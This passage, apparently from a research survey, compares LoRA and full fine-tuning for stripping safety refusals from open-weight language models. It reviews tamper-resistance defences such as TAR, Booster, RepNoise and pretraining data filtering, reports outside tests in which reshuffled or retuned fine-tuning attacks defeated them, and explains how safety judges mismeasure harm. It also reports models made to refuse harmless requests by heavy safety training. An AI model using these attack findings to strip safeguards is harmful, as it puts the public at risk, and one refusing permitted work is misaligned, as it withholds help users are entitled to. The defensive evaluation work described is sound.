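| Mistral-7B | Before training | 56.70% | 56.8% | 10.0% |
| | Full | 0.00% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
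| | LoRA | 7.15% | 53.4% | 12.6% |

LoRA added most of the safety with little loss of capability, while full fine-tuning seems to have badly damaged two of the three models. Forgotten facts can't fully explain their MMLU scores of 9.3% and 6.3%, because random guessing would score about 25%. Mou and colleagues inspected the answers and found that the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless requests. When they mixed 12,000 general examples into the training data, the fully fine-tuned Llama scored 63.4% on MMLU, higher than before any training, so it had evidently kept its knowledge.

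Excessive refusal may not explain all of the lost accuracy. With the same mixture of data, the fully fine-tuned Qwen still scored 61.4% on MATH-500, compared with 70.2% for the LoRA version trained on safety data alone. The general examples in the mixture could have caused some of that loss.

The safety results also suggest that the two methods applied unequal amounts of fine-tuning. In Qwen and Mistral, full fine-tuning blocked almost every jailbreak and LoRA let 7% to 8% through, so full fine-tuning had pushed the models further towards refusing. Lighter full fine-tuning might have matched LoRA's level of safety with less capability loss. The Llama result is the hardest to explain this way, because both methods blocked more than 99% of jailbreaks but only full fine-tuning caused a large capability loss.

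Mou and colleagues argue that safety training with LoRA doesn't interfere with the model's other abilities because LoRA confines it to a few directions nearly perpendicular to those the model already uses. The near right angles are weak evidence by themselves, since two small sets of random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. The better evidence is that safety training overlapped less with the existing directions than training on code or finance did.

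Adding refusals with LoRA can substantially reduce a model's capabilities. When Zhang, Li and colleagues tried to restore safety to a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA training on 500 examples lowered its average capability score from 77.5 to 55.8. They attribute the drop to worse instruction following. LoRA caused a much smaller loss when it removed the same model's refusals.

These experiments are also an imperfect guide to safety removal, because the large penalty for full fine-tuning may not apply there. A model that learns to refuse too much fails capability tests because it won't answer the questions, and training on compliant answers doesn't cause this problem.

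### Results with suitable settings for each method

The best-supported claim is that LoRA and full fine-tuning can remove refusals about equally well. Qi and colleagues tuned the two attacks separately and reached 80.0% and 80.6%, and the *TamperBench* searches, across many more models, averaged 0.82 and 0.81. LoRA had a larger effect in LLaVA and failed on Gemma, but both results come from comparisons without a search for each method's best settings, so they don't establish that LoRA is inherently more or less dangerous.

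The claim that LoRA loses less capability has much weaker support. When the learning rate was tuned for each method, the claim held for programming but not for maths, and neither experiment involved refusals. To test it for safety removal, researchers would need to run each method several times at different learning rates, measure refusals and capability every few steps, and compare capability at points where the models have the same refusal rate, such as 5%. None of the studies here reports such a comparison.

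For now, evaluators have good reason to test both methods and to search for settings separately for each. With one LoRA setting, Gemma-2-9B gave unsafe answers to 8.9% of 390 harmful requests, and an evaluator who tested only that setting might have called its safeguards robust. Training with a different objective at the same rank produced 79.6% unsafe answers on the same requests.

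## How much fine-tuning defended models withstand

Developers can train a model so that its safeguards are harder to remove. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. If so, a defence can only force the attacker to use more training steps or more harmful data, or to lose more of the model's capability. Researchers therefore rate defences by how much fine-tuning a safeguard survives, usually measured in training steps.

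*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) compares claims about how much fine-tuning a model withstands to the ratings of burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The time means little without the list of tools, just as a claim that a model resists 500 fine-tuning steps means little without the learning rate, batch size, data and choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

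### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed TAR (tampering attack resistance). The developer starts with a model that has an ordinary safeguard and fine-tunes a copy of it for 64 steps, as an attacker would. The developer then works out which change to the attacked copy's weights would make its safeguard stronger, applies that change to the original model, and repeats the process hundreds of times. The objective is

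$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the safeguard survives the attack, $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low if the model still handles harmless text as before, and the two $\lambda$ values set the balance between them. An exact gradient would have to trace the effect of every weight through all 64 steps. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed displacement $\Delta$. It computes the gradient at $\theta+\Delta$ and uses it to update $\theta$.

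The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible, the loss rose sharply in the first few simulated steps and then fell. To protect against the recovery of dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the attacked model to make its predictions as uncertain as possible, which eventually impeded the attacker through all 64 steps.

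The TAR defence was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mostly against fine-tuning attacks of 500 steps. The undefended model scored 70.5% on the biology part of WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge on which guessing would score 25%. With TAR, the score averaged 35.2% after 26 different attacks, compared with 61% to 66% for four other defences.

TAR protected refusals much less well. Averaged across five fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of jailbreaks succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary one.

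An average over attacks can also hide complete failures, which matter because an attacker needs only one method that works. In a hypothetical case where 20 of the 26 attacks left the biology score at 26% and the other six restored it to 66%, the average would still be 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues do report that TAR's protection varied when attackers used methods such as LoRA.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate a single harmful step instead of 64. They designed their defence for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. During safety training, Booster minimises

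$$f(w)+\lambda\left[h(w)-h\!\left(w-\alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

where $f$ is the loss on refusals and $h$ the loss on harmful answers. The part in square brackets is the amount by which one harmful step of length $\alpha$ would reduce the harmful loss. For a short step, that amount is about $\alpha\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert$, so Booster pushes the model towards weights where the harmful loss is nearly flat. Harmful examples then have small gradients, and the model learns little from them at first.

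That flatness holds only near the starting point. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), who use a closely related method in *Antibody*, warn that defences built in before fine-tuning may fail when fine-tuning runs for many steps or uses a high learning rate. Booster's own results show the protection wearing off. Huang and colleagues safety-trained Llama-2-7B with and without Booster, then fine-tuned it on a sentiment-classification task with 10% harmful examples mixed in.

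| Examples | Harmful examples | Steps | Harmfulness rate without Booster | Harmfulness rate with Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 1,000 | 13.6% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 33.7% | 8.3% |
| 1,500 | 150 | 3,000 | 63.9% | 20.1% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 4,000 | 74.0% | 33.6% |
| 2,500 | 250 | 5,000 | 75.3% | 50.9% |

With Booster, 2,000 examples did as much damage as 1,000 did without it. The later rows fit the same pattern, so in this experiment Booster roughly doubled the number of examples needed to do a given amount of damage. It did not reduce accuracy on the customer's task.

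Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning was mild despite the large number of steps. They used LoRA at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which is low for that method, and nine in ten examples were harmless. Even the undefended model reached a harmfulness rate of only 13.6% after 1,000 steps, whereas Llama-2-7b-Chat lost most of its refusals after six steps of full fine-tuning on purely harmful data.

### Claims and outside tests

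According to Qi, Wei and colleagues, TAR's developers originally claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, while the current version of the TAR paper claims hundreds. Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated three of the published 1,000-step attacks on the released TAR model, running each five times with different random seeds. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third recovered only part of the biology knowledge. In the repeated runs, results varied widely, but the best run of each attack brought the biology score above 60%, close to its level before TAR.

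Qi, Wei and colleagues found the same problem with RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always used the training examples in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. When Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times, the most harmful of the resulting models was almost as harmful as an undefended one at two of the three learning rates.

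A single run is a poor test of a defence, especially when an attacker can easily repeat the attack. If an attack succeeds in one run out of three, a developer who tries it once has a two-thirds chance of seeing the defence hold, but an attacker who tries it five times has an 87% chance of at least one success ($1-(2/3)^5\approx0.87$).

Other modest changes also reversed the developers' conclusions about their defences. Switching to widely used training software, or slightly adjusting the training settings, made several attacks more reliable. Qi, Wei and colleagues mostly used the kinds of attack that the developers said their defences could withstand, so the failures count against those claims.

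The most revealing test used data that contained none of the supposedly removed information. After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model recovered much of its biology score after training on text that the defence was meant to leave alone. Training can't restore specific facts that are in neither the model nor the data, so the defences must have suppressed much of the knowledge without erasing it.

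Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the strongest resistance they know of in tests by outside researchers is only around several hundred steps. The gap is partly due to the different units. At a batch size of 32, one pass through 10,000 examples takes 313 steps, so the two figures could describe similar amounts of fine-tuning. *TamperBench* repeats the comparison but gives the developers' claims in steps, which makes the gap look larger. Units can't explain the TAR result, though, because the claimed resistance (5,000 steps) and the successful attacks (1,000 steps) were both measured in steps.

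### Weak and strong attacks

*TamperBench* shows how much the assessment of a defence can depend on the amount of fine-tuning used to test it. Hossain and colleagues created a weak LoRA attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, partly because the developers of several defences had assumed weaker attackers. They searched for the strongest version of this attack on each undefended model, tuned the defence against it, then searched for the best weak and strong attacks on the defended model.

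Tuning the defences helped considerably against the weak attack in some models. Booster cut the StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 in the base version of Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against full-strength LoRA training, every tuned and untuned configuration of both defences scored 0.82 or above.

An evaluator who ran only the weak test on Qwen3-8B could reasonably have called Booster a success. That may be the right conclusion for a company that sells fine-tuning, if it limits customers to short runs and screens out most harmful data, but someone who downloads the weights faces no such limits. The strong and weak attacks differed in both the number of steps and the share of harmful data, so comparing them doesn't show which difference broke the defence.

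Some defences also damaged the model before anyone attacked it. Hossain and colleagues tested the version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that TAR's developers released. TAR lowered the highest StrongREJECT score across all attacks by 0.12, but the model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that 0.27 drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Since guessing scores about 0.10, the model lost more than three quarters of its score above chance.

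The capability loss was smaller in TAR's original experiments, which used easier tests. In the biology experiment, accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. In the refusal experiment, the MT-Bench conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Capability loss of this size weakens the case for a defence even if the defence makes tampering harder. Every user gets the weaker model, and a developer could also reduce the danger by simply releasing a less capable one. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, but the models' StrongREJECT scores after malicious attacks still averaged at least 0.70. Tuning reduced the capability loss in five of six cases. With Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, the loss fell from 14 points to 8.

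### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

If a model never learned something dangerous, an attacker has to teach it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a keyword list, or 8% to 9% of all documents. A gentler version used a classifier in the later part of training to keep harmless documents that the keywords had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

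They then fine-tuned the models on biology text like the text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with defences added after pretraining. The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't improve the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology, as one would expect if they lacked the knowledge.

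A model needs much more fine-tuning to relearn knowledge than to stop refusing. A few examples can remove refusals because those examples mostly bring out what the model already knows, but they can't supply missing facts. Learning how one virus behaves teaches a model little about another, so the training data must contain most of the missing facts, and the model may need to see each one many times.

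If harmful examples have about 200 answer tokens each, 100 examples contain about 20,000 tokens. The biology fine-tuning used about 15,000 times as many tokens. An attacker must also find suitable text, although Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that would be.

The 10,000-step figure still comes from the developers of the defence. O'Brien and colleagues ran two attacks with full fine-tuning and two with LoRA, all at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. LoRA usually needs a rate at least ten times that of full fine-tuning, so the LoRA attacks were probably weak. A search over learning rates like the one in *TamperBench* might find a faster way to restore the knowledge. How well filtering works may also depend on how developers do it, since Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which one version of filtering was ineffective.

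Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but none of the defences held when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied text. However, an attacker who already has the right documents may gain little from the model, because they could read the documents themselves.

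Filtering also does not seem to make refusals more durable. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works for whole areas of science or engineering, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had no refusal training. Filtering therefore protects against the misuse of specialised knowledge, but it does not make it harder to change a model's willingness to write a scam email or a threat.

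Even 10,000 steps are not expensive for a model of this size. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs, which a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates would cost about $200. Its author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes with model size, so the figure is little help in estimating the cost for a much larger model. Attackers may also have cheaper options. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure because some attacks leave the weights unchanged.

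### Repairing refusals after fine-tuning

Refusals can also return after very little training. In *Safety at One Shot* (January 2026), Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 100 harmful examples and then trained each on a single example of a refusal for ten epochs, or ten steps.

| Model | Harmfulness rate at the start | After 100 harmful examples | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
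| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair brought the share of harmful requests each model answered back to about its starting level or slightly below, so Mistral still answered a sixth of them. The repair worked equally well after 500 or 1,000 harmful examples. When the researchers had also trained the models on a useful task, such as writing database queries, the repair hardly affected performance on that task. For GPT-4.1 they used ten safety examples, because OpenAI's service doesn't accept fewer.

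The choice of safety example affects how much the harmfulness rate falls. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, three general refusals each reduced it from 95.2% to 0.3% or less, but a refusal specifically about malware reduced it only to 16.4%. Using more safety examples helped little further and noticeably reduced performance on the useful task.

This repair suits companies that fine-tune models for customers and keep control of the weights. They can run it after every job, even if they have found nothing harmful in the customer's data. Someone who customises an open-weight model for an honest purpose could use it too. But a developer who publishes weights can't make an attacker run it, and these experiments give no evidence that a repaired model would resist further harmful training.

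Defences that act during fine-tuning also depend on who controls the training, because an attacker who runs it can leave them out. The method in *Antibody* gives less weight to examples that look harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* introduced SafeHold, which adds eight fixed safety examples chosen by the provider and trains the model to keep both its original first-token probabilities and the complete refusals. In tests on code-writing models, SafeHold lowered the share of harmful requests that succeeded by an average of 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning.

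## How measurement errors distort the curves

When researchers fine-tune a model on harmless data, its harmfulness sometimes rises and then falls as training continues. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw this pattern over five epochs, and Qi and colleagues saw a smaller fall in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Either the model has started refusing again, or training has damaged it so badly that it can't give a harmful answer. The curve looks the same in both cases, but a customer could use only the model that had recovered. When the fine-tuning data is harmful, an evaluator could mistake a broken model for one that had resisted the attack.

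### Telling recovery from collapse

A harmfulness rate can't separate these explanations, but other measurements of the same model can.

| Measurement | If refusals have returned | If the model has collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusals of harmful requests | Rise | Stay rare |
| Compliance with harmless requests | Little change | Falls |
| Detail and persuasiveness of compliant answers | Little change | Fall |
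| Coherence of all answers | Little change | Falls |
| Accuracy on capability tests | Little change | Usually falls |

Hawkins and colleagues used harmless requests as a control. The same judge scored responses to harmful and harmless requests, so a general tendency to over- or undercount compliance would affect both. After one epoch, Gemma-3-1B complied with far more harmful requests and about as many harmless ones as before, which points to a real loss of safety. Qwen3-0.6B complied with fewer requests of both kinds, which suggests damage to the model. A model that had become too cautious would show the same pattern, so the control works best alongside a count of explicit refusals.

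Coherence is harder to measure. A common proxy is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising. For a text of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used GPT-2, an older language model, to calculate the perplexity of the fine-tuned models' answers. Hawkins and colleagues instead measured how well the fine-tuned models predicted existing English text, and found no sign of damage, even in Qwen3-0.6B. A model can evidently predict existing text well and still fail to answer a question, so the perplexity of its own answers is more useful. But that perplexity can also be low when a model repeats one phrase endlessly, because repetition is easy to predict.

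*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) measured refusal more directly, using the probability a model assigns to safety-related tokens when it reads a harmful request. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems mixed with harmful examples, this probability fell along with the share of safe answers. If harmfulness rises and then falls during a run, the probability should rise again if refusals are returning, but there is no particular reason for it to rise if the model has collapsed.

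### When a judge reads nonsense

Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions answered with a single letter. The models then often gave one-letter answers to the safety questions too. After training on yes-or-no questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered "FALSE" to a request for help in destroying evidence of a murder. Such answers are useless to someone with bad intentions, but the judge, Llama Guard, marked many of the one-letter answers as unsafe.

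After training on ARC, Qwen3-4B's measured harmfulness rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, and Qwen3-8B's from 6.8% to 35.8%, while both models got better at the science questions. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B with higher perplexity also tended to have higher harmfulness rates. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard was labeling responses as unsafe when they only showed a lack of capability, probably because its training data contains nothing like a harmful question followed by a single letter.

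This error can also make a defence look better than it is. SafeLoRA adjusts LoRA's weight changes after training to keep them closer to the direction of the original safety training. It reduced the harmfulness rate of Qwen3-4B trained on ARC from 48.7% to as little as 4.5%. In the Llama models, SafeLoRA also made answers more coherent. If it did the same for Qwen, part of the apparent safety gain came from more coherent answers rather than safer ones.

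The starting point of a curve may also be unreliable. Hossain and colleagues read ten of Qwen3-4B's answers to harmful requests before any tampering and found five refusals and five incoherent replies. If the model was also incoherent in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests, its unusually high starting rate of 27.0% and its apparent improvement after fine-tuning on other datasets may both be partly due to judge error. But the two teams may have prompted the model differently.

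Other scoring methods make different errors on the same text. A method that checks for stock refusal phrases counts the answer "B" as harmful because it contains none. StrongREJECT should score it near zero, because a single letter is neither specific nor convincing. As a model collapses, its harmfulness could therefore appear to rise under phrase matching and fall under StrongREJECT.

The size of the distortion depends on how often the judge is wrong at each dose. If a share $h$ of the answers is truly harmful, and the judge flags a share $s$ of the harmful answers and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the reported rate is

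$$r = s\,h + f\,(1-h)$$

Suppose $s$ is always 95%. At a low dose, 60% of answers are harmful and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so the reported rate is 59%. At a high dose, the model is often incoherent, only 30% of its answers are harmful, and the judge wrongly flags 40% of the rest. The reported rate is then 56.5%, so the curve looks almost flat even though the true rate has halved.

Judges can make many such errors on unusual text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected answers that four models gave under jailbreak attacks, and kept only those that a StrongREJECT judge had scored above 0.5. Human raters considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers harmful. Four other judges tested in the paper did little better on average than a coin flip. The paper names distorted, high-perplexity text as one cause.

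These figures exaggerate the problem for ordinary use because the researchers left out every answer that the first judge had labeled safe, including most plain refusals, which are easy to classify. They also studied jailbreaks rather than fine-tuning. To correct the reported rate, they propose multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people agree are harmful. With a precision of 0.7, a reported rate of 60% becomes 42%. For a dose curve, researchers would have to measure precision again at each dose, because a judge that is reliable on a lightly trained model may fail on a broken one. The correction also doesn't account for harmful answers that the judge missed.

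A simpler safeguard is to give the judge a third label for answers that are neither safe nor unsafe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) included such a label, "invalid". GPT-4o gave it to none of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's English answers but to 94 of the 311 Swahili ones, and labelled another 129 of the Swahili answers unsafe. Without the third label, the unsafe rate in Swahili could have been anywhere from 41% to 72%, depending on how GPT-4o labelled those 94 answers.

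An answer's style can also mislead judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 models as safety judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Fine-tuning often changes a model's tone, so a model that has merely stopped apologising may look more dangerous than it is.

### When refusals and harmfulness disagree

Even when a model's answers are coherent, its refusal rate and harmfulness rate can lead to opposite conclusions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the two rates in models trained on Alpaca, whose open-ended answers make one-letter replies unlikely. Llama Guard rated whether each exchange was unsafe, and the judge that comes with the SORRY-Bench safety test decided whether the model had complied. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, because a model can answer a risky request safely.

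In Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose overall. Someone who measured only harmfulness would have concluded that the model was recovering, although by compliance it was still getting worse. The two measures agreed more closely in larger models, whose answers are probably more coherent.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found a similar gap in answers to requests for hate speech. They scored the answers with Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. As they trained a small Llama model on Dolly, it complied with more requests, but the average toxicity of its compliant answers changed much less. A Mistral model's answers became clearly more toxic. In one example, the compliance judge counted two answers to a request for political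 insults as equally bad: a harmless remark about the economy from the Llama model (toxicity score 0.04) and a list of slurs and abuse from the Mistral model (0.90).

Judges also differ in what they are supposed to detect. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six of them. JailbreakRadar's criteria give credit for expressing willingness to help, while StrongREJECT checks for useful harmful information. An answer that enthusiastically agrees to help but provides no such information could count as a success under JailbreakRadar and a failure under StrongREJECT.

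The choice of test questions can matter just as much. Vishnubhotla and colleagues drew their harmful questions from four collections. After training on maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B was well below its original harmfulness rate on SORRY-Bench but above it on a set of 500 requests that GPT-4o had classified as harmful in intent. The choice of questions therefore determined whether the final model appeared safer or less safe than the original, but it didn't cause the late fall in harmfulness, since the rate fell over the epochs on all four collections. A combined rate gives more weight to the larger collections, so a different mix could have reversed the result.

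The language of the test could also change the measured effect of fine-tuning on safety. Hawkins and colleagues found that Gemma-3-4B generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English after training in other languages. But when they tested the Portuguese-trained version in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many as the original model had.

### One run per dose

Two models trained on the same data with the same settings can differ because of the random seed, a number that determines the order of the training examples, among other things. Fraser and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning the Llama and Mistral models on Dolly and on Alpaca, five times each with different seeds. After each of five epochs, they tested every model on SORRY-Bench's 440 requests. The largest difference was about 40 requests, when the Llama model's compliance rate after four epochs on Dolly was 73%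 with one seed and 82% with another.

If run-to-run differences follow a normal distribution, five runs usually span about 2.3 standard deviations. A nine-point span then implies a standard deviation of about 4 points for one run and 5.5 points for the difference between two runs. A study that trained one model at each dose would need a difference of about 11 points to rule out chance with 95% confidence, while a study with five runs at each dose would need about 5 points. These figures describe the noisiest case, so most comparisons should need smaller differences.

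The 30-point rise that Qi and colleagues saw in Llama between 10 and 50 harmful examples is too large for seed variation to plausibly explain. But their results can't show whether 50 and 100 examples differ by a few points.

Curves over epochs are somewhat more reliable than curves over numbers of examples. The points on an epoch curve often come from versions of a model saved during one run, so they share the same random seed. The seed's effect may shift the whole curve up or down while leaving much of its shape intact. Each dataset size needs a separate run, so random differences between runs can raise one point and lower the next.

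The model's answers also vary from one attempt to another. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely one. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models that had received no extra fine-tuning, using four temperatures and five seeds at each. Between 18% and 28% of the requests received different verdicts across the 20 attempts. The share was 5% to 12% at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% at temperature 1.0. Some of this variation came from the judge. When one judge scored Llama's answers, 32% of the verdicts were inconsistent, compared with 27% for another judge.

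Much of this noise cancels out in an average. If a fifth of SORRY-Bench's requests were coin flips and the rest always gave the same result, the standard deviation of the compliance rate would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.25}{440}}\approx 0.011$$

or 1.1 percentage points. Sampling noise of this size is unlikely to explain a nine-point gap, so the training seed was probably responsible for most of it. Fraser and colleagues did find that repeated tests of one model varied more after fine-tuning than before, so the true figure could be higher. Still, an evaluator with a limited budget will usually learn more from training extra models than from asking one model the same questions again.

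Temperature can shift average compliance as well as add noise. In Fraser and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned Llama models were always more compliant on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. Larsen found the lowest compliance, 3.0%, at temperature 1.0, but suspects that the answers had become less coherent, which can make a model look safer even when its weights have not changed.

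### Refusal or poor answers?

StrongREJECT's separate ratings can show whether a low score comes from refusals or poor answers. Hossain and colleagues report these ratings for models after harmful fine-tuning and other malicious attacks. A refusal scores zero, so dividing the average score by the share of responses that were not refusals gives the approximate quality of those responses, from 0 to 1.

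| Model after malicious attacks | StrongREJECT score | Refusal rate | Implied quality of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 0.76 | 12% | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.84 | 10% | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76 | 15% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.84 | 9% | 0.92 |

The smallest model scored 0.08 lower than the largest, mostly because its answers were vaguer and less convincing. Refusals explain only about a fifth of the gap, since the model would have scored about 0.78 if it had refused only 10% of requests. Hossain and colleagues conclude that small models' lower scores reflect lower capability rather than greater resistance.

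Qwen3-4B and its base version have the same pair of scores as the models in the other comparison, but for a different reason. If Qwen3-4B had refused as rarely as its base version, it would have scored about 0.81, so refusals explain roughly two thirds of the gap between them. The overall scores alone don't show that this gap comes mainly from refusals and the other mainly from capability.

The ratings also show that the TAR defence preserved some refusals. After malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR still refused 38% of requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model and about 9% to 13% for four other defended versions. However, TAR also severely reduced the model's capabilities.

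The same calculation would be useful along a dose curve. If a model's score fell from 0.8 to 0.5 between two doses while its refusal rate stayed at 10%, the quality of its other answers would have dropped from 0.89 to 0.56, which would be evidence of damage. If the refusal rate had instead risen to 44%, the quality of the other answers would have stayed at 0.89, and recovery would be the better explanation.

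### What explains the late fall

No single explanation fits all the studies. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter models, collapse is unlikely to be the main cause. Accuracy on the training tasks was still rising, and Llama Guard tended to classify incoherent answers as unsafe, so collapse should have raised measured harmfulness. Renewed refusals are more plausible, especially as harmfulness and compliance agreed more closely in larger models. But a model trained on maths might also answer a harmful request with a coherent but irrelevant calculation, which would lower harmfulness without any refusal. Counting explicit refusals at each epoch would distinguish between these two explanations.

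Llama-3.2-1B's compliance, by contrast, rose as its harmfulness score fell. Its answers apparently became less harmful, or the judge became worse at detecting harm in them. In either case, the lower score is poor evidence that the model had started refusing again.

GPT-3.5 Turbo used refusal phrases more often after extra epochs, which supports the idea that its safety recovered. But the nine-point drop in harmfulness is not clearly larger than the variation between seeds in the noisiest case that Fraser and colleagues found. Curves measured through a provider's fine-tuning service may also partly reflect the provider's own safeguards. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service in 2025, it became less harmful than the original model, and they suspect that OpenAI was applying extra safety measures.

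Collapse remains the best explanation for the five-epoch runs in which Hawkins and colleagues saw compliance fall to zero, because their updates were so strong. But even here it is an inference, since their evidence from harmless requests comes from shorter runs.

Some models show no late fall. In Fraser and colleagues' Llama and Mistral runs, compliance rose or stayed at its higher level through all five epochs. Fraser and colleagues used a tenth of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' peak learning rate and measured compliance instead of harmfulness. Either difference could explain why the results differ.

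### What a dose study should report

To separate safety removal from damage, a study needs at least four measurements at every dose, including before training.

| Measurement | Minimum to report |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Explicit refusals of harmful requests, with refusals of harmless requests as a control |
| Answer quality | Specificity and convincingness of the answers that were not refusals |
| Coherence | Perplexity of the model's own answers and the share that a judge or reader calls invalid |
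| Capability | A broad knowledge test and a test with written reasoning |

Researchers should repeat the training with several seeds and report the spread as well as the average. Five seeds would be a reasonable minimum for claiming a difference of five to ten points, and fewer would be enough for a jump from 5% to 90%. They also need to report the temperature, judge, threshold and test questions, and keep them the same for every point on the curve. *Position* (2025), a critique of current safety evaluations, lists skipping manual checks and ignoring excessive refusals among the field's common faults.

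The manual checks should cover each dose separately to reveal any change in the judge's error rate. Reading 100 randomly chosen flagged answers at one dose would estimate the judge's precision to within about ten percentage points. Reading some unflagged answers as well would show how much harm the judge misses.

These requirements need not multiply the amount of training. If the learning rate is constant, researchers can save ten versions of the model during each of five runs, which gives ten doses with five seeds each. If the rate declines during the run, a version saved halfway is not equivalent to a complete run of half the length, so each dose needs its own set of runs.
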